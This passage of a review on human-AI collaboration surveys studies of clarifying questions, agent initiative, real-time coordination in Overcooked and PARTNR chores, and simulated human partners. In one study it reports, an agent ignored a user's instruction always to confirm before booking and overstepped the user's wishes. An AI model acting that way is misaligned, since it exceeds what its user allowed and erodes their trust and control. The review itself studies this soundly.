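In the second part of the study, 27 people played 77 games with GLM-4.6, knowing that their partner was an AI. The agents showed the same kinds of behaviour, and people generally rated them well. They liked agents that worked towards the goal without instructions, said what they planned to do and shared out the work. But some found the agents too independent, and others had to give them detailed instructions. Some praised the agents' quick responses, while others complained that the agents were slow to react and decide. The study had no human-human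 pairs, so it can't show whether a person would have been a better partner.

### Who adds to a story

*Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate* (Fundal, Bizzoni and colleagues, 2026) compares all three kinds of pair in a task with no right answer. Two writers took turns adding to a story, and all writers received the same instructions. The researchers analysed 36 stories by human pairs, 97 by a person and a model, and 80 by two copies of a model. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B.

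To measure who introduced new material, the researchers used another language model, Gemma 4 31B, to calculate each word's surprisal, which is −log₂ of its probability. A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. If the story so far makes a turn much easier to predict, the turn adds little that is new. In the mixed pairs, the earlier story reduced the surprisal of the models' turns by 52.8% and that of people's turns by 30.2%, so people introduced more new material.

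The researchers also measured how much each turn helped to predict the next one:

uptake = (surprisal of next turn without this turn − surprisal with it) / surprisal without it

If one writer introduces a dragon and the other continues with the dragon, uptake is high.

| Who wrote the turn | A person wrote the next turn | A model wrote the next turn |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 17.2% | 30.0% |
| Model | 12.0% | 38.4% |

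In mixed pairs, the models built on what people wrote much more than people built on what the models wrote (30.0% against 12.0%). The table shows that this depended more on who was replying than on who wrote the previous turn. Models built heavily on their partner's turn whether the partner was a person or a model, while people did so less, even with another person.

Fundal and colleagues tested whether text by other language models is simply easier for Gemma to predict. They replaced the earlier part of each story with part of an unrelated one, and most of the predictability disappeared for both kinds of writer. The models' turns therefore did depend more on the particular story than people's did.

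The mixed pairs divided the work unevenly, with the person introducing ideas and the model elaborating on them. Nobody scored the stories for quality, so this imbalance is not evidence of a performance gap. A writer with plenty of ideas might want such a partner, but one who was stuck would get less help from it.

### How often models ask

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) looked for questions in logs of real conversations with OpenAI models. People sought or offered clarification in 6% of their turns and the models in 2%. People also made 15.6 times as many follow-up requests, in which a speaker who has understood their partner asks for something more. In 45% of their turns, the models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for.

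The threefold difference in clarification is between users and assistants, whose roles differ. In conversations where a person played the assistant, Shaikh and colleagues found that the assistants clarified in 2% of their turns, the same rate as the models, and their users in 3%. These conversations involved different and perhaps clearer tasks, so the equal rates don't prove that the models asked enough. But they give little support to the idea that models clarify less than a person would in the same role. The evidence that models follow up less than a person would is stronger, because users of human assistants made only 1.7 times as many follow-ups as the assistants did.

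The researchers then collected about 1,700 opening requests, only some of which needed a question in response. The models they tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, responded appropriately to 96% of the requests that needed no question, but to only 2% of those that did.

Later models ask clarifying questions much more readily, at least in some tests. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), the average score for asking them was 24%, but GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus scored between 62% and 81%. Questions can still be rare in real work. *SWE-chat* (2026) reports that the programming agent Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or pushed back on half of their prompts. Many turns needed no question, though, and a user may object to a mistake that no question would have prevented.

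The models seem to phrase questions well but often fail to notice when they need to ask one. In *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but these were usually good. *iPrefBench* (2026) finds the same pattern in agents that operate a phone.

Asking more often is not enough, though. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested 13 models in consultations where a simulated client revealed important facts only gradually. The number of rounds explained less than 1% of the variation in success between models, while the precision and order of their questions explained 76%. Models that ask precise questions may also be better at the rest of the task, so the 76% doesn't show how much the questions themselves helped.

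An agent that asks a question must also use the reply. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), a trained Qwen model chose correctly between asking and answering about 94% of the time, but only about a third of its final answers were right.

### Training for the whole conversation

One reason why models rarely ask is that developers often train them to produce the best single reply. A question completes none of the task by itself, so it can lose to a confident guess. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead judged each reply by what happened afterwards. For each possible reply, GPT-4o mini played the user and continued the conversation for a few turns. The training then favoured replies with a higher average value of

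reward = task success + rated interactivity − penalty for length

In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text into words. The untrained model guesses several details, such as whether to remove common words, and gets some of them wrong. The trained model first asks the user a question. The question alone gets no credit for task success, but the simulated conversation that follows ends in a correct program.

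The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and compared the result with the original model and with a version whose prompt encouraged it to ask questions. These are the results with simulated users for the version that Wu and colleagues trained with online feedback:

| Task and measure | Original model | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, similarity to a reference text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
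| Code that passed its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues summarise this as an 18.5% average improvement over the better alternative, but the absolute differences range from 1.8 to 4 points. In mathematics, the trained model solved 33 of 200 problems and the prompted model solved 25.

They also asked 201 people to write a document with one of the three assistants. People with CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those with the original model and spent 10.4% less time. The version prompted to ask questions was the slowest, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". Training therefore produced more useful initiative than a general instruction to ask questions. But the training also rewarded brevity and task success, so the improvement can't be credited to questions alone. The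 study also had no human pairs for comparison.

CollabLLM also sometimes asked for clarification when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions about texts, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. On clear questions, it asked 28% of the time, compared with 10% for the original. If 100 of 1,000 questions were ambiguous, training would add about 37 useful requests and 163 unnecessary ones. *CollabBench* (2026) applies related training to cooperative games.

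### When following is the better choice

Users often want an agent to do what they ask and no more. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users with different backgrounds put the same computer tasks in their own words. In 11% of the runs that scored lower than with the original wording, the user had asked for a draft or to review the work first. The agent correctly stopped, but the automatic checker marked the task as incomplete.

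Asking a question also has a cost. It is worth asking if

chance of a wrong guess × cost of the mistake > cost of the question

assuming that the answer would prevent the mistake. If an agent has a 20% chance of guessing wrongly and the mistake would cost ten minutes, a question is worth up to two minutes of the person's time. The cost rises when several agents need the same person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) therefore considers alternatives, such as looking for the answer in old records or working on something that doesn't depend on it.

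Unrequested action can reduce trust even when the result is right. Oh and colleagues showed 30 people records of a simulated week with an agent. On average, trust fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent that had respected the user's wishes overstepped them, and rose by only 1.27 points when it began to respect them again. In one record, the agent ignored an instruction always to get confirmation before booking study sessions, which is different from making a suggestion that the user is free to reject. Timing also mattered. People accepted correct help that competed with their current work in only 27% of cases, but accepted help prepared while they were away in 98%, even if it needed correction.

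The escape room is a more direct test of initiative, because people worked with the robot and the same model ran both versions. Participants had an average of 98 interactions with the proactive robot and 29 with the reactive one. But 13 of the 14 pairs with the reactive robot solved the room, compared with 10 of 14 with the proactive one. Vitry and colleagues report p = 0.077, which matches a test that counts all 56 people separately. Since both members of a pair share one result, the test should count the 28 pairs instead, which gives p of about 0.33. The experiment therefore doesn't show that initiative did harm, but it gives no sign of a benefit either. The proactive robot also answered remarks that the two people made to each other, which is a crude form of initiative.

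People new to robots rated the proactive version as more competent, while those who had used robots before rated the reactive version as more intelligent. The researchers compared many small groups, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Letting an AI lead can also be risky, as people directed by GPT-5.2 in the basket game did poorly.

### Separating initiative from understanding

None of these studies shows that initiative itself raises the joint score of a person and an agent. An agent that makes good proposals usually also understands the task well, and a clarifying question helps partly by improving the agent's understanding.

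Li and colleagues tried to separate the two with GPT-6 Astra. When they forced it to ask at least one question before acting, the share of requirements it met fell slightly, from 43.4% to 42.1%. Showing it the user's profile didn't recover the lost points either. Across all nine models, in 60% of the runs that lost points, the agent had dealt with what the user said and still got something wrong. More initiative would not necessarily have prevented those errors. But the users were simulated, and a forced question is a poor substitute for one the agent has a reason to ask.

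A better test would keep the agent the same and vary only whether its initiative reaches the person. In every game, the agent would write down any proposal, question or objection it wanted to make. The software would deliver these messages in a random half of the games and withhold them in the rest, where the agent would just follow instructions. Until the first such message, players in the two groups would have the same understanding on average. If people then scored higher in the games where messages were delivered, initiative would have caused the improvement.

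A third group would test whether the benefit came from the information the agent gained. For this group, the software would withhold the agent's messages but give it the true answers to its questions. This is possible in a game like the placement task, where the software knows both boards. If this group scored as well as the one with delivered messages, the agent mainly needed the information. If the group with delivered messages still scored higher, then proposing, objecting or drawing the person into the decision also helped.

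Leader pairs scored lowest in the placement game, but they chose to play that way, so researchers should also test human pairs with a randomly appointed leader. If these pairs fell as far below other human pairs as the mixed pairs do, a lack of initiative could account for most of the performance gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups, with a standard deviation of 10, researchers would need about 63 pairs per group, or 189 across the three groups.

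## Acting at the same time in a shared space

Slow replies did not lower the score in the placement game, because the score did not depend on time. When two players act at once in the same space, however, the situation keeps changing while an agent decides what to do. Its partner may finish the job it was about to start, take the object it needed or block its way. Researchers have studied this mainly in simulated homes and in versions of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and serve orders in a small kitchen.

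### What a slow reply costs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, built a version of Overcooked that runs in real time, with one step every 0.25 seconds. The players make burgers. Beef burns if they leave it too long, and they lose points when an order expires. If an agent stands still until its language model replies, it loses

steps lost = reply time / length of a step

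A ten-second reply therefore costs 10 / 0.25 = 40 steps. In the experiments with people, a game lasted 500 steps, or just over two minutes:

| Reply time | Steps lost per reply | Most replies in one game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 2 | 250 |
| 2 seconds | 8 | 62 |
| 10 seconds | 40 | 12 |
| 30 seconds | 120 | 4 |

Even these maximums leave no time to carry out the actions. An agent can do more with each reply if the model chooses a whole job, such as preparing the lettuce, and ordinary software handles the individual moves.

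A plan can still be out of date by the time it arrives. Suppose the partner spoils the agent's plan at random moments, once every 20 seconds on average. The chance that a plan is still good when it arrives is e^(−reply time in seconds / 20), which is 95% after one second, 61% after ten and 22% after thirty. A model that thinks for longer may reason better and still send a useless plan, because the plan is based on the kitchen as it was when the model started.

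*Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) describes two levels of coordination in Overcooked. Players have to divide up the jobs, so that they don't both fetch a dish when only one soup is cooking, and they have to avoid bumping into each other. Delay makes both harder. If two people set off for the same dish, whoever notices first can do something else. If one player is an agent that looks at the kitchen only between replies, the person always has to be the one who notices. The agent also blocks the person's way in a narrow passage for as long as its reply takes.

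Zhang and colleagues first had each language model play 20 games alone. Models with fewer than 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) replied quickly, but their actions earned almost nothing. Some larger models chose good actions but finished with negative scores because they missed so many orders. Models that reason at length before answering, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored lower than many smaller ones. A simple program with handwritten rules scored higher than all the language models.

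### Household tasks in PARTNR

The largest of these tests with real people is still PARTNR, a benchmark of simulated chores that Chang and colleagues at Meta published in 2024. A typical task is to wash the dishes and then put them on the shelves. Players know the layout of the house but have to find the objects. One player controls a human figure, and the other controls a robot that can carry things and open furniture but can't clean, fill or switch on anything.

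The study had 129 participants. In the mixed pairs, one of two language models controlled the robot: Llama 3.1 70B, without further training, or Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers had trained on the larger model's successful runs and which replied 8.6 times faster. In the table, wasted actions are those that brought the task no closer to completion.

| Team | Tasks completed | Steps | Steps before first pickup | Steps after first pickup | Robot's share of the work | Wasted actions |
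|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93% | 3,047 | 2,459 | 588 | – | 9% |
| Two people | 93% | 2,370 | 1,762 | 607 | 59% | 15% |
| Person and Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 4,268 | 2,624 | 1,643 | 16% | 12% |
| Person and trained Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 3,443 | 2,165 | 1,278 | 26% | 13% |

All the teams completed nearly the same share of tasks, so the performance gap is in how long they took. Two people needed 22% fewer steps than one. A person with the 70B model needed 40% more steps than a person alone and 80% more than two people. The ratios for these comparisons in the paper's abstract, 1.1 and 1.5, are the better of the two results and come from the smaller, faster model.

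The fifth column of the table is the difference between the averages in the third and fourth columns, and it is meaningful only if both averages cover the same games. If they do, two people were faster than one only in finding the first object, presumably because they could search two rooms at once. They took slightly longer than one person to do the rest. Pairs with the 8B model also found their first object sooner than a person alone, by 294 steps. But the rest of the task, when the partners had to divide the remaining work and finish it, took them longer than a person alone by more than twice that many steps.

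Two people wasted a larger share of their actions than the mixed pairs did, so duplicated work is not a good explanation for the lost time. The robot's small contribution explains why the mixed pairs gained little from it, but not why they were slower than a person alone. If the robot had done nothing, the person should still have finished in about 3,000 steps. The person may have waited for the robot, or searched for things it had already moved. In the tests with two AI agents, a task continued until both had declared it finished. If the same rule applied with people, a slow robot would have added steps after the work was done.

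Speed seems to have mattered a great deal. With a simulated human controlled by Llama 3.1 70B, the two models performed almost alike as the robot. The larger one completed 73% of tasks in 3,295 steps, and the smaller one 70% in 3,229. With real people, the smaller one saved 824 steps and did more of the work. The large model did about 60% of the work with a simulated human but 16% with a real person. Real people don't wait several seconds before each decision, so they had probably done many of the jobs before the robot got to them.

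Chang and colleagues contrast the 93% success rate of people with 30% for an unaided LLM planner, but much of that difference comes from perception and movement rather than planning or partnership. The two agents behind the 30% figure, both controlled by Llama 3.1 70B, recognised objects with imperfect software and carried out movements with imperfect learned skills. With perfect information about the objects it had seen, the same model completed 57% of tasks, and with perfect movements as well, 73%. Better perception therefore closed 27 of the 63 percentage points, and better movement another 16. The remaining 20 are a fairer measure of how far the model's planning fell short, though people had to see and move for themselves. The researchers had also removed every task that nobody could solve in six attempts.

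The tests without people show more clearly how coordination slows agents down. A single Llama agent with perfect skills and perception needed 2,519 steps. Adding a second agent with its own planner raised this to 3,295 without increasing the number of tasks completed. When one model controlled both bodies, and so didn't have to predict what a partner would do, the figure was 2,298, which is fewer steps than the single agent needed.

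### What newer models have reached on PARTNR

Later studies mostly assume perfect skills and perception, so their results should be compared with the earlier 73%, not the 30%. In *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (Li, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3-mini completed 77% of tasks and GPT-4o 73%, with separate planners and a partial view of the house. Both needed about 5,000 steps or more. Each model ran for ten hours, so the slower ones completed fewer tasks, and the four-point difference could easily be chance.

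*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) reached 83.6% with DeepSeek V3.2 in October 2026. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B reached 76.2% in the same conditions, so about seven points of the improvement came from the newer model.

Their main interest was in what an agent needs to know about its partner. The two agents couldn't talk. In some runs, agents in the same room could see what the other was doing, such as picking up an apple. In others, they automatically exchanged everything they knew about where objects were. Finally, some agents had to predict their partner's next action before choosing their own. These are the results for DeepSeek V3.2:

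| What the agents received | Tasks completed | Steps | Unnecessary moves | Tasks completed when also predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 82.3% | 3,857 | 38.2% | 75.2% |
| Object locations | 82.2% | 2,951 | 34.8% | 75.6% |
| Partner's current activity | 83.6% | 3,112 | 28.1% | 78.4% |
| Both | 82.4% | 2,794 | 27.5% | 80.0% |

Knowing the locations of objects saved the most time, and seeing the partner's activity prevented the most unnecessary moves. Neither changed the success rate by much. Predicting the partner's actions lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and information that the researchers tried. They suggest that an agent leaves a job alone when it expects its partner to do it, so the job goes undone if the prediction is wrong. The predictions were often wrong, and even with complete knowledge of the house, the Llama models misjudged the type of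 the partner's next action more than half the time.

The robot did between 52% and 61% of the work in every run, yet it usually finished first and left the simulated human to complete the task alone. Some jobs can't start until others are done. For example, only the human can wash plates, and each plate has to reach the sink first. The order in which the robot does its jobs therefore matters, because even a robot that does more than half of them can leave its partner with a long wait or a lot of work to finish alone.

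In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) gave pairs of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large a chat channel. They counted a conflict whenever both agents were choosing an action and picked the same one for the same object. Chat reduced conflicts by 41 to 93 percentage points, but pairs that chatted completed fewer tasks than silent pairs, so avoiding conflicts evidently isn't enough to complete the tasks.

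None of these three studies included people, so they can't show whether a person working with a newer model would now do better than a person working alone.

### How DPT-Agent keeps moving while it thinks

A model that is too slow to choose every action can instead adjust a faster program that chooses them. Zhang and colleagues designed DPT-Agent this way for their burger kitchen. It is named after dual process theory, the idea in psychology that people have a quick, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one.

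The quick part is a finite-state machine, a program that moves between a fixed set of states according to rules. It chooses a job based on what is happening in the kitchen, such as preparing an ingredient, assembling a burger or serving it. Another program finds a path and converts the job into individual moves. Neither needs a language model, so the agent always has something to do.

Meanwhile, the slow part works in the background:

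1. A language model reads the history of the game, including both players' actions and the points they earned. It writes a short description of the person's habits and apparent plans, and of how the agent could fit in with them.
2. The model then uses this description and the score so far to revise a written set of guidelines for the agent's own behaviour.
3. From the description, the guidelines and the most recent events, the model writes code that changes the rules of the finite-state machine.

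Suppose the person keeps chopping lettuce, and the agent's rules also put lettuce first. The model detects the pattern and writes a rule that puts beef first. If this takes ten seconds, or 40 steps, the agent keeps following its old rules in the meantime and perhaps chops one lettuce too many. The pair's division of labour is slightly outdated during the delay, but this slows them down much less than an idle cook would.

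The benefit was largest for slow models. Zhang and colleagues paired the agents with simple programs that each did a single job, such as preparing beef. They compared DPT-Agent with ReAct, a common method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini scored −43 with ReAct and 55 with DPT-Agent. Across 17 models, the average score was 12 with ReAct and 47 with DPT-Agent. DPT-Agent still averaged 44 without the description of the partner, so nearly all of the gain came from letting the agent act while the model was thinking.

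The experiment with people used GPT-4o mini for all the agents. Of 71 students, 68 provided valid data, 36 on one map and 32 on the other. Each student played two games with each of four agents, in random order. All four agents used a finite-state machine as their quick part and differed only in the slow part. One alternative for the slow part was Reflexion, in which a model writes down lessons from its earlier attempts.

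| Slow part | Mean score, map 1 | Mean score, map 2 | Agent's share of the work, maps 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 99.0 | 115.0 | 51%, 49% |
| Reflexion | 97.8 | 119.7 | 53%, 51% |
| DPT-Agent without partner description | 103.2 | 152.0 | 62%, 62% |
| Full DPT-Agent | 111.5 | 160.6 | 62%, 59% |

On the second map, reflecting in the background added more than 30 points. The partner description added about 8 points on each map. Zhang and colleagues call that gain significant, but the standard errors of these means range from 5 to 8 points, so a difference of 8 could be chance. In their rankings, the students preferred the full agent on the first map and the version without the partner description on the second.

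It is also unclear how much of the score is due to the language model. The handwritten rules did well alone, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that DPT-Agent doesn't consistently outperform them. None of the students played with the rules alone, a comparison that would have shown what GPT-4o mini added. The experiment also doesn't compare the agents with a human partner, so it doesn't measure the performance gap between them.

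### DPMT and the value of modelling the partner

*DPMT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar agent that uses language models for both its fast and slow parts. In the fast part, a small model, such as Llama 13B, picks whichever available job it calculates to be the most probable continuation of its prompt. GPT-4o works more slowly in the background and reasons about the person in three stages. It first infers what they know about the ingredients, orders and tools. It then uses this to infer their style, such as whether they complete whole orders alone or stick to chopping. Finally, it infers what they intend to do next and which job they are trying to finish.

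In one experiment, a human player followed a fixed strategy on three maps, with five games per condition. DPMT scored 121, 101 and 104 on the respective maps. Without its reasoning about the partner, it scored 44, 23 and 9, and often blocked the person's way, repeated work or let dishes burn. Thirty people who played however they liked also scored highest with DPMT. They rated it just above 4 out of 5 on every map and gave the version without partner reasoning a rating of about 2.

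These differences are far larger than the 8 points in DPT-Agent, but the two comparisons remove different things. Without its partner description, DPT-Agent still has a language model that reviews the game and rewrites the rules. DPMT uses GPT-4o only to reason about the partner, so removing that reasoning leaves a small model with no help from a large one. Some of the drop may come from losing GPT-4o's general good sense about the kitchen. Li and colleagues also removed the three stages one at a time, and the score fell each time, which is better evidence that the individual inferences are useful.

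Both agents performed better when they modelled the person, whereas predicting the partner's next action hurt performance in PARTNR. One possible reason is that habits last longer than actions. If a person usually prepares the lettuce, that will probably still be true in ten seconds, when a prediction that she is about to pick up the knife would be out of date. The quick part of DPT-Agent and DPMT also keeps checking the current state of the kitchen, which limits the damage from a wrong guess.

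### Collab-Overcooked and a game without a clock

Models also fail at cooking together when they have unlimited time to reply, so slow replies can't be the whole problem. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a kitchen between two agents. One has the ingredients, dishes, a chopping board and a blender, and the other has the pot, the oven and the delivery point. Anything they pass to each other has to go over a shared counter. Only one agent knows the recipe, so it has to tell the other what to do. The game counts steps and does not advance while a model is generating its reply. A pair fails if it takes more than 1.5 times as many steps as the best possible solution.

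The 30 recipes have six levels of difficulty, depending on how many actions one agent has to perform to help the other. GPT-4o was the best of ten models at the easier levels, and even its success rate collapsed as the number rose:

| Level | Helping actions needed | GPT-4o pairs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 94% |
| 2 | 5 | 86% |
| 3 | 7 | 68% |
| 4 | 9 | 34% |
| 5 | 12 | 2% |
| 6 | 17 | 4% |

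Sun and colleagues then tested five pairs of people. The participants' screen showed exactly the information in the models' prompts, in a more readable layout. Each pair attempted two recipes per level, for a total of ten attempts per level. The pairs were nearly perfect at every level.

This control rules out several explanations for the models' lower success rates. The people had no extra information, and speed gave them no advantage because the clock stopped while the models were processing. The instructions must also have been clear enough for a pair to succeed. Ten attempts per level give only an imprecise estimate of the human success rate, but even nine successes out of ten would be compatible only with a true rate of about 55% or higher, far above GPT-4o's 2% and 4%. The people may have benefited from practice over their 12 recipes, but that can't account for much of a difference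 this large.

Most of the models were better at carrying out a request than at making the right one. To see why, Sun and colleagues separately tested five successive helping actions from level 3. The models usually requested the first action correctly but did worse on later ones, either asking too early or repeating a request their partner had already fulfilled. Recipes that spelled out every action helped, but accuracy still declined along the sequence. Most of that decline disappeared when they moved a later action to the top of the recipe. The models could therefore make the request but lost their place in the recipe, much as GPT-5.2 did when it described baskets in the wrong order.

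Sun and colleagues did not test pairs made up of a person and an LLM. A person who knows the recipe might keep a GPT-4o partner on track, since GPT-4o was better at following requests than making them. If only GPT-4o knew the recipe, the person would depend on a partner that asks for the wrong thing at the wrong time.

### High scores with little interdependence

A good joint score doesn't prove that two players worked together. In many Overcooked kitchens one cook can do everything, so a person may make up for a partner who contributes little. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025; published at the AAAI conference in 2026) proposes a way to measure how much the players rely on each other.

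They describe every action by the conditions it needs and the effects it has. Two actions by different players are interdependent if

effects of the giver's action ⊆ conditions of the receiver's later action

where ⊆ means "are all among". For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter, and the other can then pick it up. Such a handover is constructive if it meets two further requirements. The object has to end up in the finished product, here a soup that the pair delivers. It also must not go round in a circle, as it would if the giver later got the same onion back or the receiver had already held it. Constructive interdependence is the number of handovers that meet both requirements.

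The study used four agents, COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP, none of them language models. They had learned the game by trial and error with a varied population of artificial partners. After a pilot with five people, 31 others played with the agents in two kitchens. Cooperation was optional in one kitchen, but in the other a counter separated the cooks and neither could make a soup alone. An ignored handover is one that the person started and the agent did not take up.

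| Agent | Optional: score | Optional: constructive handovers | Optional: ignored | Required: score | Required: constructive handovers | Required: ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, people playing with COLE earned the highest score in the table, with fewer than two constructive handovers per game. Across games in that kitchen, score and handovers were barely related (a correlation of 0.19), compared with a correlation of 0.81 where cooperation was required.

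The stronger correlation is less informative than it appears, because counting handovers in the divided kitchen is close to counting soups. Each soup is worth 20 points and requires three onions and a dish to cross the counter, so there is one handover for every 5 points. Dividing the scores in the table by 5 gives almost exactly the number of handovers. The measure adds information only where players can choose whether to hand items over.

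Even there, a pair with few handovers may be working well together, for example if each cook makes their own soup and keeps out of the other's way. Biswas and colleagues also retrained three of the agents with an extra reward for constructive handovers. The agents then made more of these handovers but scored about the same on the task, so a lack of them had not been holding the score down.

The ignored handovers are more worrying, because a person who puts out an onion for a partner has wasted the trip if the partner ignores it. But the measure counts any object placed on the counter, so some of those onions may have been put down only to free the player's hands. When a scripted partner kept passing onions across the counter according to a fixed plan, so that every onion was meant as a handover, MEP ignored 76% of them, COLE 89%, and HSP and FCP all of them.

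Researchers could test whether an agent helps in the optional kitchen by having people cook there alone and comparing the scores, as Chang and colleagues did with household chores. They could then count handovers to see whether any gain came from working together or just from having a second cook. Counting handovers requires only a record of both players' actions, so it would work equally well for language-model agents such as DPT-Agent.

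## Testing with copies and simulated people instead of real partners

None of the three later PARTNR studies paired the agent with a real person. This is normal in the field, where most tests use a human proxy, a program that stands in for a human partner during training or testing.

Researchers test agents with copies and simulated people mainly to save time. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave each participant 35 to 40 minutes to hold four customer-service conversations with an agent. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 31 language models as simulated customers on 165 tasks, which makes at least 5,115 conversations. At the same pace, people would have needed about 750 to 850 hours. Programs can hold many conversations at once and don't drop out halfway. Researchers can also rerun the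 same program after every change to the agent, whereas a person who plays twice remembers the first game. Training requires even more games, since an agent may have to play thousands before it improves.

### Copies of the same agent

The simplest substitute for a human partner is a copy of the agent. In self-play, researchers run the same model in both roles, so they don't have to build a separate partner. The two copies share a vocabulary, a reply speed and a way of reading instructions. The agent therefore doesn't have to handle a partner who invents nicknames it finds strange or loses patience with long messages, as a person might. As a result, self-play can lead researchers to overestimate how well an agent would work with people, as it did with GPT-5 in the tangram game and possibly with the solver agent in the route-planning game.

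Copies can also fail together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program, working in its own copy of the code, and the two could message each other at any time. Software then merged their changes, and the pair succeeded only if the result passed the tests for both features. The features were compatible, but in 77% of the tasks the reference solutions conflicted when written separately, so the agents usually had to coordinate.

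Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the success rate of a single agent that wrote both features. Exchanging messages reduced conflicts between their changes but did not raise the success rate. Khatua and colleagues found that agents sent vague or late messages, broke promises and made wrong assumptions about what their partners were doing. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes one agent warning its partner not to add a section because doing so would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the code that the first agent was writing.

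Some of the difference comes from dividing the work. The single agent could see everything it had written, while the partners couldn't see each other's code. Two programmers might also do worse than one under these conditions, but the experiment had no human pairs. It also had no pairs of a person and an agent, and a person who received that warning might have moved the section to avoid the conflict. A low self-play score suggests a problem with the agent, but it doesn't predict how the agent would score with a person.

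### Partners cloned from human play

A proxy can also learn from recordings of people. In behaviour cloning, researchers use recorded games to train a model to predict the action a person took in each situation. During a test, the model predicts what a person would do at each step, and the software carries out that action.

*ProAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used such clones to test an early LLM agent for Overcooked. The agent's software describes the kitchen in text. A language model analyses the description, predicts what the partner intends to do and chooses a job for the agent. Ordinary software then works out the moves, and corrects the stored prediction if the partner does something else. In one kitchen, the full agent scored 204. It scored 184 without the predictions about its partner, and 100 without either the predictions or the written analysis.

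The researchers paired ProAgent with five clones in five kitchens, in 400-step games. In four of the kitchens, it outscored five agents trained through self-play or with populations of artificial partners. On average, it beat the best earlier method by more than 10%. The paper presents these results under the heading "Collaborating with Humans", but no person played with ProAgent. The researchers say they used clones because human data were hard to collect and earlier work had done the same.

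A clone copies common human actions without the reasons for them. If the recordings come from many players, it may blend their habits into a player unlike any of them. It also has no examples to imitate in situations that the recordings don't include. An LLM agent could easily create such a situation, for example by leaving onions where human cooks never put them, and the clone might then act nothing like a person.

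A fixed clone also can't adapt to its partner. After a minute, a person may notice that the agent always fetches the dishes and stop fetching them, but the clone will keep following the patterns in its training data. The clone also doesn't become impatient if the game pauses while the language model replies. ProAgent couldn't chat with the clones, so the test couldn't show how people would respond to proposals or questions. The result is evidence that ProAgent copes well with human-like movements in a kitchen, which is only part of working with a person.

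### Language models with a personality

A language model can talk as well as act, and researchers can change its behaviour by describing a character in the prompt. *CollabBench* uses this method to create varied partners for two games. One is a household game in which two players find and deliver objects, and the other is a version of Overcooked with messages. The profiles are based on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits that includes extraversion and openness. The researchers made them in four stages:

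1. They wrote prompts that set each trait to low, medium or high and linked it to behaviour in the game. Several language models played with these prompts, recording their reasoning and actions.
2. Software grouped similar stretches of play. A language model then summarised each group as a profile of how such a player thinks and acts.
3. A language model played new games with each profile while another model looked for inconsistencies. The judge checked whether the reasoning fitted the personality and whether the actions fitted the reasoning.
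4. The researchers kept the profiles with the highest scores, and experts checked them.

The judge gave each inconsistency a penalty from 1 to 5, depending on how serious it was. For both kinds of consistency, the score of a profile was the average over its games of

5 − a × total penalty − b × largest penalty + c × number of reasoning steps

where a, b and c are fixed weights. The last term compensates for long games, which give a player more chances to slip. The final score is a weighted average of the two.

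This procedure would remove a supposedly reserved player who sends messages all the time. Because it filters for consistency, it could also discard realistic behaviour as an error, since a quiet person may write a great deal when a plan goes wrong. None of the four stages uses recordings of human play, so a profile can pass them all without resembling any real player.

With DeepSeek-V3.1 playing the varied partners, pairs needed 9.3% more steps in the household game than pairs with a standard partner, and their cooking scores were 23.1% lower. Failure to adapt may not fully explain this drop, because some profiles describe players who hesitate or avoid communicating, and a pair with a weaker player will usually score lower however well the other one adapts. To see how much knowledge of the partner could help, the researchers also gave GPT-5.2 the partner's profile and the criteria for judging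 its conduct. In the household game, it needed about 61 steps in one player position and 60 in the other, compared with 67 and 63 without this information. In the cooking game, its score rose in one position and fell slightly in the other.

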